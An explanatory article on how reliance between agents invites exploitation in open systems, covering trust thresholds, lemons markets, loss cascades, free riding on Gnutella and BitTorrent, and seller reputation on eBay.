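# Exploitation of agents that depend on others for resources and services in open systems

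## How depending on another agent invites exploitation

In an open system, agents of any origin can join or leave, and no single party controls them all. An agent is a person, organisation or program that acts towards its own goals or those of its owner. Online marketplaces and file-sharing networks are open systems, and so are the newer networks of language-model agents, programs in which a large language model chooses and carries out actions through software tools. Very few agents in an open system can supply everything they need. An online shop relies on a courier, the courier relies on a garage, and the garage may well order its parts from the shop. In each exchange, the agent that relies on another for a resource or service is the dependent, and the agent that supplies it is the provider. The same agent is often a dependent in one exchange and a provider in another on the same day.

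Depending on other agents benefits everyone as long as providers deliver. But the dependent agent normally commits first, by paying or turning down alternatives, before the provider acts. Yu, Shen and colleagues (2013) argue in the computer-science review *A Survey of Multi-Agent Trust Management Systems* that this reliance exposes agents to exploitation, which can cause serious breakdowns if nobody mitigates it. Breakdown here means that mutually beneficial exchanges stop or that the system no longer does its job.

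The first half of that claim is hard to dispute once agents pursue their own interests, which is an assumption that nearly all the research in the survey shares. The second half is an empirical matter, and the evidence in 2013 was thin. Yu and colleagues found that over 80% of the papers they examined from leading conferences between 2002 and 2012 tested their ideas in simulations. A simulation can show that cheating could ruin a system, but not how often it does. (In the survey's own simulation, honest providers lose their good ratings through sheer overload, which is damage of a different sort.)

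The problem is harder to fix in open systems because nobody can fix it alone. A company that runs every program in its own claims department can inspect them all and switch off the one that misbehaves. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, contrasts that situation with open environments, where agents meet on public infrastructure without a central governing authority. Some failures there arise between agents, and no single organisation's controls cover them.

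### What counts as exploitation

An agent exploits another when it gains at the other's expense by using the reliance between them in a way that breaks the terms it rested on. A courier whose van accidentally skids into a river causes the customer a loss but gains nothing from it, so this is not exploitation.

Incompetence is a harder case. *Rational Models* (Raub, 2017), a sociologist's account of trust and cooperation, separates doubts about whether a provider can deliver from doubts about whether it has a reason to cheat, and concentrates on the latter. The distinction also matters for software. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026) describes language-model agents that return fluent, well-formed but wrong answers with no sign of doubt, and classes these answers as honest reports of mistaken beliefs. An owner who knows that the agent fails at contract law but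 advertises it for contract law anyway is exploiting customers, even though they receive the same wrong answer.

Hard bargaining falls outside the definition for another reason, which is that the terms are known before anyone relies on them. A plumber who quotes double for a Sunday visit may be overcharging, but the householder knows the price while still free to call someone else. If the plumber instead quotes the ordinary rate and doubles it once the pipes have been taken apart, the terms have changed after the householder came to rely on them.

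Dependents can exploit providers as well. A buyer may take delivery and then delay payment. When a group relies on a common pool that its members fill, each member is tempted to free ride by using what others contribute while contributing nothing. Raub illustrates this with a standard game in which *n* people can pay into a pot, the pot grows by a factor *m* that is larger than 1 but smaller than *n*, and everyone receives an equal share. With four people and a doubling pot, each unit that a member pays in brings that member back only half a unit. Each member therefore does best by paying nothing, whatever the others do, although all four would double their money if everyone paid in full.

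### The openings that dependence creates

Ramchurn, Huynh and Jennings (2004), in *Trust in multi-agent systems*, concluded that the leading models of trust between agents are all meant to reduce uncertainty in interactions. It helps to ask what a dependent agent is uncertain about, because different limits on its knowledge or freedom expose it to different kinds of abuse.

Before a deal, some facts about the quality of a service are known only to its provider. This hidden quality lets the provider misrepresent the service. The usual example is the private seller of a used car who knows that the gearbox is failing. Directories of AI agents have the same problem. Mittal points out that a listing specifies how to invoke a skill and what form the answer will take, but has no field for how often the answer is right, so careful and careless providers publish the same listing.

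Hidden action is conduct by the provider, after the deal is made, that the dependent cannot observe. It lets the provider skimp. For example, a cleaner booked for three hours can leave after two while the owner is at work. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001) gives the older example of a tenant farmer whose landlord cannot see how hard the farmer works. In a network of AI agents, the provider can switch to a cheaper model without changing its listing. With some services, which economists call credence goods, the buyer cannot tell even afterwards whether the service was the right one.

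A dependent may also see what is happening but be unable to leave easily. This allows hold-up, in which the provider worsens the terms once the dependent is locked in. A kitchen fitter who tears out the old kitchen and then asks for another thousand pounds is relying on rivals not wanting to finish the job. A contract gives only partial protection. Raub, following the sociologist Émile Durkheim, notes that a contract covering every possible circumstance would cost too much to write, if anyone could write it at all, so the provider can reopen the bargain over whatever the contract leaves out.

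The last opening for exploitation is the provider's identity. Where identities are easy to replace, a roofer known for leaking roofs can close the firm and reopen next month under another name. This is whitewashing, dropping an identity with a bad record and returning under a new one. The same roofer might then post thirty positive reviews from invented customers. This is a Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many independent agents. Both work against reputation systems, the records of past conduct, usually ratings, that agents consult before relying on someone. Most research on such systems rests on the assumption that a provider has at least one identity by which others can recognise it, which Yu and colleagues list as fundamental to the field.

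### Relying on someone once

Suppose a dependent is considering a single deal with a stranger. Honest service would leave it better off by *G* than if it had not relied on anyone, and cheating would leave it worse off by *L*. If *p* is the chance that the provider is honest, relying pays on average when *pG* is greater than (1 − *p*)*L*, which rearranges to

*p* > *L* / (*G* + *L*).

If an agent gains 3 when a provider is honest and loses 5 when it is not, relying on the provider is worthwhile only if the chance of honesty exceeds 5/8, or 62.5%, so a provider who is honest three times in five is not reliable enough.

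The sociologist James Coleman put the same condition in terms of odds. His *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems* argues that relying on someone is a bet, and that a person who neither seeks nor avoids risk should place it when the odds that the trust is justified, *p*/(1 − *p*), exceed the ratio of the possible loss to the possible gain, *L*/*G*. Coleman's example is a Norwegian shipowner who telephoned the London merchant bank Hambros late on a Friday because an Amsterdam shipyard would not release one of his ships without £200,000 in cash. The bank's manager arranged the payment within minutes, without a contract or any paperwork. If the future business the bank hoped for was worth £5,000, a figure chosen only for illustration, the manager needed to be more than 97.5% sure of repayment. The manager knew the possible loss exactly and the possible gain only vaguely, but was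 least certain of the chance of repayment, which is why Coleman thinks people in this position put so much effort into gathering information.

Nothing so far explains why a provider would be honest. Raub describes an experiment that isolates this problem. One player has 20 points and can keep them or send them to a second player. If she sends them, they triple to 60, and the second player either returns 30 or keeps it all. If they play only once and he cares only about points, he keeps all 60. She can predict this, so she keeps her 20 and he gets nothing, when each could have had 30. The exchange fails because she has good reason to fear being cheated, even though nobody has cheated.

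The first player's prospects improve if some second players would be ashamed to keep everything. She should then send her points if more than two thirds of second players are like this, which is again Coleman's condition, given a possible loss of 20 and a possible gain of 10. Raub's version of the game derives that condition from the players' incentives, whereas Coleman assumes it as a principle of rational choice.

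### When the relationship continues

Repetition can make honesty pay even for a provider with no scruples. Take a provider who earns a margin of 2 each time it serves a customer honestly and 5 if it cheats, and suppose that a cheated customer never returns. Let *w* be the weight the provider puts on the next period, which one can read as the chance that there will be a next period at all. Honesty brings 2 now, 2*w* next time, 2*w*² after that and so on, a total of 2/(1 − *w*). Cheating brings 5 and then nothing. Honesty is at least as good when

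*w* ≥ 1 − (honest margin / gain from cheating) = 1 − 2/5 = 0.6.

When the probability of another round is 0.6, the relationship lasts 2.5 rounds on average. An honest margin of 2 per round then adds up to 5, the same as the gain from cheating once. In the game with 20 points, the break-even probability is 0.5.

Raub gives a more general form, (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*), where *T* is the gain from cheating, *R* the honest margin and *P* what the provider earns per period after the customer has gone. The example above sets *P* at zero, which is often optimistic in an open system because the provider can look for a new victim. If a cheat can still earn 1 per period under a new name, the required weight rises from 0.6 to 0.75. If the new name brings in 2, as much as honest service would, the required weight is 1, and no realistic prospect of future business will keep the provider honest. Whitewashing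 is so harmful because it removes the penalty for cheating while leaving the temptation unchanged.

A reputation system discourages exploitation. Two strangers in a large market may never meet again, so a provider has little to fear from losing one customer. If that customer can tell everyone else, the provider risks losing all its future trade, and must weigh the gain from exploiting one customer against the value of its dealings with the whole market.

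The formula has other limits. It gives the conditions under which honesty can last, but a relationship in which neither agent relies on the other is also stable, and the formula doesn't guarantee that two agents will reach the better outcome. It also assumes that the dependent can recognise cheating. When the dependent sees only the result, a bad outcome may be due to abuse or bad luck. According to Raub, a dependent that forgives everything therefore invites constant cheating, while one that leaves for good after the first disappointment loses honest providers. The best available policy is to withhold business sometimes, so even a well-run relationship will have periods in which both sides lose.

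A known end date makes the problem worse. Suppose both sides know that the tenth deal will be the last. The provider has no future custom to protect in that deal, so it will cheat, and the dependent will not rely on it. The ninth deal then has no future to protect either, because the tenth will not happen whatever the provider does now. The same reasoning rules out the eighth, and so on back to the first. This argument requires both sides to be certain that the provider would cheat at the end, so a reasonable chance that the provider is scrupulous is enough to undermine it. Some agents also do not reason this way. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) reports that markets of language-model agents broke down in one-off play, but customers came back when the agents met repeatedly over a finite number of rounds. A provider that alone knows it is about to leave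 is a harder problem in practice, because its customers still decide whether to rely on it as if there will be future deals.

### How a market empties

The discussion so far concerns one dependent and one provider. The explanation of how a whole system can fail owes most to the economist George Akerlof. In *The Market for "Lemons"*, Akerlof (1970) asked what happens to honest sellers when buyers cannot tell them from dishonest ones ("lemon" is American slang for a bad car). The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences later set out the argument with just two levels of quality, and a numerical example makes it easy to follow.

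Say that a good service costs 6 to provide and is worth 10 to the buyer, while a bad one costs 1 and is worth 2. Both are worth trading at the right price. Buyers who cannot tell them apart, but who know that a share *q* of providers is good, will pay at most the average value:

10*q* + 2(1 − *q*) = 2 + 8*q*.

Good providers need a price of at least 6, and 2 + 8*q* is less than 6 whenever *q* is below one half. At *q* = 0.4 buyers offer at most 5.2, so a good provider loses 0.8 on every sale and leaves. Buyers then expect only bad service and pay at most 2. Each good service no longer supplied was worth 4 more than it cost, and that value is lost. Bad providers also lose, because their margin falls from 4.2 at a price of 5.2 to at most 1.

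A market that starts with *q* well above one half may still be unsafe. At *q* = 0.8, buyers will pay up to 8.4. At that price a good provider earns 2.4 per sale and a bad one earns 7.4, so a good provider could gain 5 per sale by lowering its standards if nobody could trace the bad service back to it. Mittal expects the same pressure in open networks of AI agents, where reliability costs money for computing and testing but earns no premium, so providers capable of it stop paying for it. This argument is theoretical, and Mittal reports no measurements from an actual market.

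With many grades of quality, the result can be more extreme. In Akerlof's own model, car quality is spread evenly between 0 and 2. Owners value a car at its quality and buyers value it at one and a half times its quality, so every car ought to change hands. But at any price *p* up to 2, only owners of cars with a quality below *p* will sell. The average quality on offer is then *p*/2, which buyers value at only three quarters of *p*, so they won't buy at any price and no cars are sold.

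Akerlof concluded that the cost of dishonesty includes both what cheated buyers lose and the honest business that cheats drive out. The second loss can be much larger, but it never appears in a list of complaints, because nobody complains about a service that was never offered. Buyers also have to spend effort checking what they buy. Akerlof mentions Indian households picking through rice from the local bazaar for stones that someone had deliberately added, of the same colour and shape as the grains.

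Markets have defences against hidden quality, and most used-car markets do exist. A guarantee moves the risk to the seller, a brand name lets disappointed buyers avoid that brand in future, and a licence certifies a minimum of skill. Akerlof discusses all three, but warns that institutions that protect buyers tend to concentrate power, with bad effects of their own. If everyone joins a marketplace because it vets its sellers, few sellers can easily leave, which may expose them to hold-up.

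*When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) tested whether real buyers pull back in the way the model requires. Each of 330 participants made thirty decisions, such as whether a hotel review was genuine, and could hand any of them to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and lemons 15%. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten systems were lemons. Participants who saw either no information about quality or only an accuracy label handed over about 60% of their decisions when three systems were lemons, and still about a third when nine were. Without labels, handing over a decision was a good bet with three lemons and a very bad one with nine, so people did it too little in the first case and too much in the second.

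That suggests buyers withdraw more slowly than Akerlof's arithmetic predicts and are exploited more in the meantime, since those who stay in a bad market keep paying for lemons. The experiment doesn't show how good providers would respond, because its prices were fixed and it had no real sellers. Hidden quality also doesn't explain all of the withdrawal, since participants in a further group could identify the one good system with certainty and still handed over only 58% of their decisions.

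### Losses that travel along a chain

In Akerlof's market, the providers who leave have no dealings with one another, and each leaves because the price no longer covers its costs. In a cascade, by contrast, a loss or failure spreads from one agent to those that depend on it, then to those that depend on them. It can bring down agents who judged their own partners well and never met the agent that caused the first loss or failure.

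Coleman's shipowner was at the end of such a chain. The Amsterdam bank paid the shipyard because it trusted Hambros, and Hambros had asked it to pay because it trusted the shipowner. If the shipowner had defaulted, Hambros would still have owed the Amsterdam bank the £200,000. Coleman distinguishes intermediaries who guarantee a debt, as Hambros did, from those who only give advice. When an adviser vouches for the wrong person, the adviser loses credibility, but whoever took the advice bears the loss. A guarantor bears the loss itself and, if its reserves are large enough, keeps it from spreading to others.

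How far a loss spreads depends on those reserves. A lender might borrow 70 from its depositors, add 30 of its own and lend the 100 to a single trader. If the trader repays 80, the lender loses 20 but its depositors get everything back. If the trader repays 60, the lender loses its 30 and its depositors lose 10. If one of those depositors is another lender with thin reserves, the loss spreads further.

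Bad work, like bad debt, can pass down a chain of agents. Mittal imagines a planning agent that hands part of a contract review to a second agent, which passes some of it to a third, which calls on a fourth. If each of the three helpers is right 85% of the time and their errors are independent, all three will be right about 61% of the time (0.85³), and no agent in the chain reports a problem. Having several agents vote on the answer may not help much, because models with similar training tend to fail on the same inputs.

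The two processes need different remedies. Where good providers are withdrawing because buyers cannot recognise them, a credible label can bring them back. A label does little for a lender whose money is already with a failing trader, but a reserve helps, as does a second provider who does not depend on the first one's supplier. The two processes can also reinforce each other. When one lender fails, the depositors of every other lender have reason to lower their estimate of *q*, and sound lenders may lose their funding even though they never lent to the one that failed.

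## Free riding in file-sharing networks

In most of the examples so far, the provider cheats a customer who has paid. In file-sharing networks, the providers are usually the ones exploited, because some users download files using other members' resources and supply nothing themselves. These networks let users copy music, films and software directly from one another's computers. As *A Measurement Study of Peer-to-Peer File Sharing Systems* points out, they usually have no central infrastructure of their own and depend on resources their members volunteer.

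### How Gnutella worked

Gnutella appeared in March 2000. Its predecessor, Napster, kept a central index of its users' files, but Gnutella had no central server. A new user's program contacted one of a few well-known machines, obtained the addresses of other users and connected to several of them as neighbours. To look for a song, the program sent a query to its neighbours, which forwarded it to theirs, and so on. Each query carried a counter that fell by one at every step, and the query stopped when the counter reached zero. Any machine with a matching file sent its address back along the same path, and the searcher downloaded the file directly from that machine.

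A user depended on strangers for files and for the upload capacity to send them. The software forwarded other people's queries automatically, so everyone contributed that much, but sharing files was optional.

Free riders take up scarce upload capacity. Copying a song leaves the original intact, but a machine can serve only a few downloads at once, so a free rider who occupies one of those places keeps somebody else waiting.

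Users who share nothing also make searches worse, even if they never download anything. Suppose each machine has four neighbours and a query travels five steps without reaching the same machine twice. It reaches 4 + 12 + 36 + 108 + 324 = 484 machines, and the searcher cannot find files on any others. The searcher has 484 collections to look through if all of these machines share files, but only about 73 if 85% of them share nothing.

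It is debatable whether free riding on Gnutella was exploitation in the strict sense. The software never required anyone to share, and a user who enjoys giving files away may not feel cheated. But the network was useful only because enough people did share, and those people served the files and took on much of the legal risk for everyone else.

### How many people shared

Adar and Huberman (2000) were the first to measure the problem, in *Free riding on Gnutella*. They modified a Gnutella program to log the messages passing through it and ran it for 24 hours over a weekend in August 2000. Machines on the network regularly announced how many files they were sharing, and the log captured these announcements. After removing addresses that several computers might have shared, they counted 33,335 machines offering a total of about 3.1 million files.

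Of these machines, 22,084 (66%) shared nothing. The figure rises to 69% after allowing for downloads that fail because of how both machines connect to the internet. The top 1% of machines offered 37% of the files, and the top 20% offered 98%.

Much of what people shared interested no one. Of the 11,585 machines that shared files, 63% never answered a query in the sample. The 1% that answered the most, about 116 machines, sent 47% of the answers. The machine that answered the most queries offered only 695 files, and across the network the number of files a machine shared had almost no bearing on how many queries it answered.

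These figures measure only what people offered. Gnutella hid the origin of each query, so Adar and Huberman could not match downloads to users, and some of those who shared nothing may also have downloaded nothing. Slow connections don't seem to explain the result, because the number of files coming from each internet domain rose almost in proportion to its number of users, whether they mostly had modems or faster cable lines.

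Hughes, Coulson and Walkerdine updated the analysis five years later in *Free riding on Gnutella revisited* (2005) and concluded that the network's overall performance was getting worse. Feldman and Chuang, who summarize these results in *Overcoming Free-Riding Behavior in Peer-to-Peer Systems*, report that free riders had grown to 85% of users.

### The collapse that did not come

Adar and Huberman warned that free riding might eventually make networks like Gnutella useless. They expected the few machines with popular files to reach capacity and stay there, so that most users could not download from them. As more users joined, more of the remaining files would also fall outside the reach of any one search. *Free Riding in Peer-to-Peer Networks* (2009) adds that overburdened contributors may leave and take their files with them, which makes the network less attractive to everyone else.

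Adar and Huberman also saw a legal danger. They argued that the record industry could go after the small number of machines that supplied most of the music, and so had no need to sue every user, which many users believed it could never do.

In September 2003 the American record industry began suing individual file sharers across several networks, starting with 261 people who were offering, on average, more than a thousand songs each. Users who only downloaded were much harder to find. Sharing already used some of a user's bandwidth, and now it also carried the risk of a lawsuit.

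Gnutella survived free riding partly because it grew. The share of users who contributed fell from a third to 15%, but by 2005 the network had more than a million users online at a time. That meant about 150,000 contributors, up from about 11,000 when the network had 33,000 machines. Developers had also reorganised the network so that well-connected machines acted as hubs, which let a search reach many more users.

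Lawsuits did much more visible damage to Gnutella than free riding did. In June 2005 the US Supreme Court ruled that a company that promotes its software as a tool for copyright infringement can be liable for what its users do. One of the companies in the case distributed Morpheus, a Gnutella program. In October 2010 a federal court in New York ordered the company behind LimeWire, the most popular Gnutella program, to disable its file-sharing functions, and in 2011 LimeWire agreed to pay record companies $105 million. Other Gnutella programs kept working, but the network never regained its former importance. Many users had already moved to BitTorrent or legal streaming, so the lawsuits probably don't explain the whole decline. It is hard to say how much free riding contributed by making Gnutella worse than the alternatives.

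### A model of generosity

Some people share even though they would be better off free riding. Feldman, Papadimitriou and colleagues modelled this in *Free-riding and whitewashing in peer-to-peer systems* (2006). In their model, each user has a level of generosity, or willingness to contribute, that only that user knows. Contributing places a burden on users, which grows as contributors become fewer. Users contribute if their generosity exceeds this burden, and free ride otherwise.

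Feldman and Chuang give the burden on each contributor as 1/*x*, where *x* is the share of users who contribute. For example, if every user makes one request a day and the contributors divide the work equally, each contributor handles one request a day when everyone contributes and four when only a quarter do.

How many users contribute depends on how generosity varies among them. To take a simple case for illustration, suppose it is spread evenly between 0 and some maximum *m*. The share of users whose generosity exceeds 1/*x* is then 1 − 1/(*mx*), as long as 1/*x* is no larger than *m*. Participation holds steady when this share equals the share already contributing:

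*x* = 1 − 1/(*mx*).

Multiplying by *x* and rearranging gives *x*² − *x* + 1/*m* = 0, which has the solutions

*x* = ½ (1 ± √(1 − 4/*m*)).

If *m* is 6.25, the solutions are 0.8 and 0.2. The network is stable at 80% participation. If something temporarily cuts participation to 50%, the cost rises to 2, but 68% of users are generous enough to accept that, so participation climbs back. The other solution, 20%, is a tipping point. If participation drops to 18%, the cost rises to about 5.6, and only 11% of users will accept it. With 11% contributing, the cost is 9, which is more than even the most generous user will accept, so everyone stops contributing.

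When *m* is less than 4, the equation has no real solution and the only steady level of participation is zero. Participation changes abruptly at this threshold. Half the users can go on contributing indefinitely when *m* is 4, but when *m* is 3.8, a network that starts with half its users contributing falls to 47%, then 44%, 41%, 35%, 26% and finally zero. The users are only slightly less generous than when *m* is 4, but each departure adds to the load on those who remain and drives out the least generous of them. Akerlof's market empties in a similar way, except that a falling price drives out the good sellers.

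Above the threshold, each increase in generosity adds less to participation. Raising *m* from 4 to 5 lifts stable participation from 50% to 72%, but raising *m* from 5 to 6 lifts it only to 79%. Feldman and Chuang describe the same pattern in the model's general results, with collapse below a threshold of generosity and diminishing returns above it.

Generosity was clearly not spread evenly among Gnutella's users, since an even spread cannot produce stable participation below half. A small core of very generous users fits the network better. Suppose that 15% of users have a generosity of 10 and the rest have none. Each contributor bears a cost of about 6.7, which is less than 10, so all of them keep sharing and the network survives with 85% of its users free riding. If lawsuits frightened off a little over a third of the contributors, the cost would pass 10 and the rest would stop sharing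 too.

The model easily accommodates both cases, which is also a weakness. *Club Formation by Rational Sharing* points out that the model does not explain where generosity comes from. Without a separate way to measure generosity, one can find a distribution to fit almost any level of sharing after the fact, but it is hard to predict which networks are close to collapse. The more modest conclusion that heavy free riding need not destroy a network doesn't depend on this model. Krishnan, Smith and colleagues (2008) reached it with different models in *The Virtual Commons* and contrasted it with earlier predictions of imminent collapse.

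### Penalties and new names

If generosity is too low to sustain a network, its designers can give free riders worse service. Near the threshold, even a small penalty can make a large difference. If free riders in the failing network, where *m* is 3.8, lose service worth 0.5 to them, users contribute when their generosity exceeds 1/*x* − 0.5. A network that starts with half its users contributing then climbs to about 80%.

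Free riders can escape the penalty by whitewashing, which means rejoining under a new name, because other users cannot tell them from genuine newcomers. If users can change names freely, the penalty has no effect and the network collapses as it would without it.

One remedy is to give every newcomer poor service for a while. A whitewasher then gains nothing by coming back under a new identity, but honest newcomers get poor service too, and the loss to the network depends on how quickly its membership turns over. Suppose newcomers receive half the normal service in their first week. The network loses 1% of its service if people stay for 50 weeks on average, and 25% if they stay for two. In the early version of the Feldman model, published in the 2004 workshop papers of the computer-networking conference SIGCOMM, penalising all newcomers likewise does serious harm only when turnover is high.

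A trusted authority could instead issue each person a single identity that they cannot replace, so that newcomers need no penalty. Gnutella had no such authority, and creating one would have made it less open. Feldman and Chuang describe a compromise in which users treat strangers according to how previous strangers behaved. This spares honest newcomers the penalty when whitewashers are rare.

### BitTorrent's answer

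Requiring people to share had not worked well. Adar and Huberman recall that earlier dial-up bulletin boards required an upload before each download, and that users responded by uploading their own bad artwork or files of random text. Napster automatically shared users' downloads with everyone else, but users often got around this feature. Some also pretended to have a slow modem so that others would download from someone else.

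BitTorrent, which the programmer Bram Cohen released in 2001, rewards users for the data they send. People who want the same file form a group called a swarm, and a server called a tracker gives each of them a list of other members. The file is divided into small pieces, so members can trade pieces long before they have a full copy. Members who have a full copy and continue to upload it are called seeds.

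While downloading, each program uploads to the few members that have recently sent it data fastest and refuses most others. It updates this selection every ten seconds. It also uploads to one member chosen at random, regardless of how much that member has sent, and normally picks a new one every thirty seconds. This random choice lets newcomers obtain their first pieces, which they can then trade, and helps every program find better partners.

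This design makes cheating much less damaging. Two strangers may exchange data for hundreds of rounds during a single download, even if they never meet again, so each has a reason to keep the other sending. If one stops, the other has wasted only a few seconds of upload capacity. Because each program judges its partners by its own experience, there are no ratings to forge. Taking a new name doesn't help much either, since a member without a history has to wait to be chosen at random.

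The limited evidence available in 2005 suggested that reciprocity helped. Feldman and Chuang cite measurements by Andrade and colleagues, who found more cooperation in several BitTorrent networks than in other file-sharing systems. But the incentive to upload is stronger in some swarms than in others. Typpi's *Game theory in peer-to-peer networks* describes simulations with one seed and 40 downloaders. Those who uploaded most finished first when the seed was fast, but when it was slow, everyone finished at about the same time regardless of how much they had uploaded. This was presumably because they were waiting for the seed to release the same missing pieces.

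### Programs built to cheat

Researchers soon wrote programs to exploit the data that BitTorrent users still gave away. BitThief, from ETH Zurich, downloaded entire files without uploading any data. Typpi explains that it never announced which pieces it had, so it always looked like a newcomer with nothing to offer. It never built up a history, so it did not need to change its name. It got its data from seeds and from the places that other users assigned at random. To receive more, it asked the tracker for addresses more often than a normal program would, and it accepted any piece on offer instead of looking for rare ones first.

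In *Free-riding in BitTorrent Networks with the Large View Exploit*, Sirivianos, Park and colleagues modified an ordinary program so that it learned of far more members than usual, connected to all of them and uploaded nothing. In most common kinds of public swarm, it downloaded faster than an unmodified program. Feldman and Chuang also cite experiments by Jun and Ahamad in which a free rider could finish as quickly as a contributor. In these swarms, reciprocity did not make contributing worthwhile, which is its main purpose.

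BitTyrant, which researchers at the University of Washington released in 2007, exploited its partners more subtly. A standard program divides its upload capacity equally among its trading partners, so a fast machine often gives more than it needs to. If a partner will keep trading with anyone who sends it at least 10 units a second, a machine that sends it 25 gains nothing from the extra 15. BitTyrant gradually reduced what it sent to each partner until the partner stopped returning data, then raised it again slightly. It used the capacity it saved to trade with additional partners, starting with those that returned the most data for each unit it sent. On real swarms, the median performance gain for a machine with a 1-megabit connection was 70%.

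That gain came from fast users who uploaded more than they had to. The researchers found that when everyone in a swarm used a strategic program, average performance could be worse than with standard software. A single user could gain a lot by switching to BitTyrant, but if all the generous users switched too, there would be less generosity to exploit.

BitTorrent nevertheless survived. Typpi attributes this to altruism and to the fact that uploading burdens most people so little that they have little reason to look for a way to cheat. Ordinary BitTorrent programs also upload by default, so free riding takes more effort than contributing. On Gnutella, by contrast, users were free riders by default until they chose files to share.

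The design also limits how much free riders can take. Suppose a program uploads equally to four trading partners and one random member. Free riders can get only the random place, so they take at most a fifth of the program's upload capacity as long as it has enough honest partners. Seeds are more exposed because they have finished downloading and need nothing in return. If too many seeds leave, a swarm can lose the last copy of some piece, and then nobody can complete the file. This affects only people who want that file, because each swarm is a separate exchange. Its failure doesn't spread to other swarms the way a loss can spread along a chain of lenders.

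The standard rules give people no reason to keep seeding once their download finishes. Some communities therefore run private trackers, which admit members by invitation, record how much each one uploads and downloads, and expel those who contribute too little. *Institutional solutions to free-riding in peer-to-peer networks* treats such rules among online pirates as a form of self-government, which has to work even though the threat of legal punishment discourages members from contributing.

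A strict ratio rule, which requires members to upload at least as much as they download, can also cause problems for honest members. Total uploads across a community must equal total downloads, so if one member uploads more than they download, at least one other must upload less. A member who is willing to upload may fall short because nobody still needs the file.

Members in that position had a reason to falsify their figures, and doing so was not difficult. Typpi explains that the trackers relied on each member's program to report how much it had uploaded, and did not verify the figure. A program called GreedyTorrent sat between the user's software and the tracker and inflated the number. It could, for example, report an upload total equal to the download total, so that someone who had contributed almost nothing appeared to have a perfect record.

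## Sellers who exploit rating systems

Online marketplaces, unlike BitTorrent's private trackers, base a member's record on what other people report. After a sale, the buyer rates the seller, and later buyers see the ratings before they pay, so a seller who cheats even a one-time customer can lose future business.

The auction site eBay ran the best-known early rating system. Buyers usually paid first and then waited for the goods, so a dishonest seller could keep the money and send nothing. Once an auction ended, buyer and seller could each give the other +1, 0 or −1 and add a one-line comment. A seller's score started at zero and equaled the number of people who had left a positive rating minus the number who had left a negative one. eBay displayed this score beside everything the seller listed.

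*The value of reputation on eBay* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2006) sets out two conditions for such scores to deter cheating. Buyers must leave ratings, although ratings help only other people. They must also pay more to sellers with good records, since a seller has no reason to protect a record that brings in no extra money. About half of buyers left ratings, which is more than self-interest would predict, apparently out of the same courtesy that makes people say thank you in a shop.

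### What a good record was worth

Sellers with high scores may also write better descriptions and answer questions faster, so their higher prices don't prove that buyers care about the score. To isolate the score's effect, Resnick and colleagues had one dealer sell under several names. John Swanson, a co-author who sold vintage postcards, had a net score above 2,000 and a single negative rating. He opened seven new accounts and prepared 200 pairs of closely matched lots. A random draw decided which lot in each pair he sold under his usual name and which under a new one, and he gave buyers the same service under both.

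Swanson's established account sold 63% of its lots and the new accounts sold 56%. Taking prices and unsold lots together, Resnick and colleagues estimated that buyers would pay 8.1% more to the established account, with a plausible range from slightly below zero to about 19%. The public score may not explain the whole difference. People who had rated Swanson before the experiment made up 24% of the bidders on his established account, counted lot by lot, but only 11% on the new ones, and some of them may have been relying on their own experience of him.

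Whether the 8% premium keeps a seller honest depends on how many more sales the seller plans to make. On a typical $15 lot, the premium is about $1.20. Suppose a seller who takes the money and sends nothing saves $8 in stock and postage but permanently loses the premium. The premium on seven later sales would exceed that saving, so Swanson, who listed dozens of items a week, had a strong reason to be honest. Someone planning only five more sales would gain by cheating. The calculation also overstates the deterrent, because a single complaint barely lowers a score of 2,000. A seller with that score could cheat quite a few people before buyers noticed.

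In a second experiment, the researchers bought lots from three of the new accounts and left one or two negative ratings on each, complaining that the goods were not as described. They compared these accounts with three clean ones over 35 more pairs of lots. The clean accounts sold 16 lots and those with negative ratings sold 14, and the researchers found no price penalty. With so few sales, they could have missed a modest effect. Resnick and colleagues also admit that posting two of the complaints within a minute of each other may have looked suspicious. Their main explanation for the lack of a measurable effect is that most buyers saw only the net score and never clicked through to the details.

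Those buyers were ignoring useful information. In earlier eBay data, sellers with 5 to 20 positive ratings and no blemish received a neutral or negative rating on 0.7% of their sales, compared with 2.5% for sellers with the same number of positive ratings and one earlier blemish.

### Sellers on their way out

Cabral and Hortacsu (2010) followed eBay sellers over time in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation* and found a much stronger reaction to complaints than the postcard experiment had. A seller's sales grew by 5% a week before the first negative rating and shrank by 8% a week afterwards. A change to eBay's site may explain part of the difference. In 2003, after the postcard experiment, eBay began to show the percentage of positive ratings next to the net score, and an earlier version of the paper found that the percentage affected prices only from then on.

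Further negative ratings arrived 25% faster than the first and did much less damage. The faster pace is consistent with some sellers letting their standards slip once they no longer have a spotless record to protect. Buyers may also complain more readily after someone else has.

In the same data, sellers received more negative ratings just before they left eBay than their lifetime average. This fits the theory that ratings stop deterring bad service once a seller has no future sales to lose. It does not prove deliberate cheating, because a seller whose business is failing may post parcels late and then give up. Cabral and Hortacsu also found that sellers with worse reputations were more likely to leave, so bad ratings may have caused some of the exits.

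### Why newcomers pay for other people's cheating

A seller with a bad record can leave and come back under a new name, as whitewashers do in file sharing. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) analyzes how this harms everyone else. In its model, players meet a random partner in each period. If both behave well, each gains 1. If only one cheats, the cheater gains 2 and the victim loses 1. If both cheat, neither gains anything. After each period, a fraction α of the players leaves and new players take their places.

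When nobody can change names, players can keep one another honest by treating others well unless they misbehaved last time. This fails when name changes are free, because a cheat can collect the payoff of 2 for cheating, pick a new name and be welcomed as a newcomer. The players could threaten to stop cooperating altogether after any offence, but then one malicious player or one typing error would end cooperation for everyone.

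What does work is the file-sharing remedy of treating every newcomer badly for a while. In this model, newcomers pay their dues by letting established players sometimes cheat them. Each such encounter takes 2 from the newcomer and gives the established player only 1 more, so the group as a whole loses. On average the loss is a share

α / (2 − α)

of what full cooperation would yield. If players stay for ten periods on average, α is 0.1 and the loss is about 5%. If they stay for four, it is about 14%.

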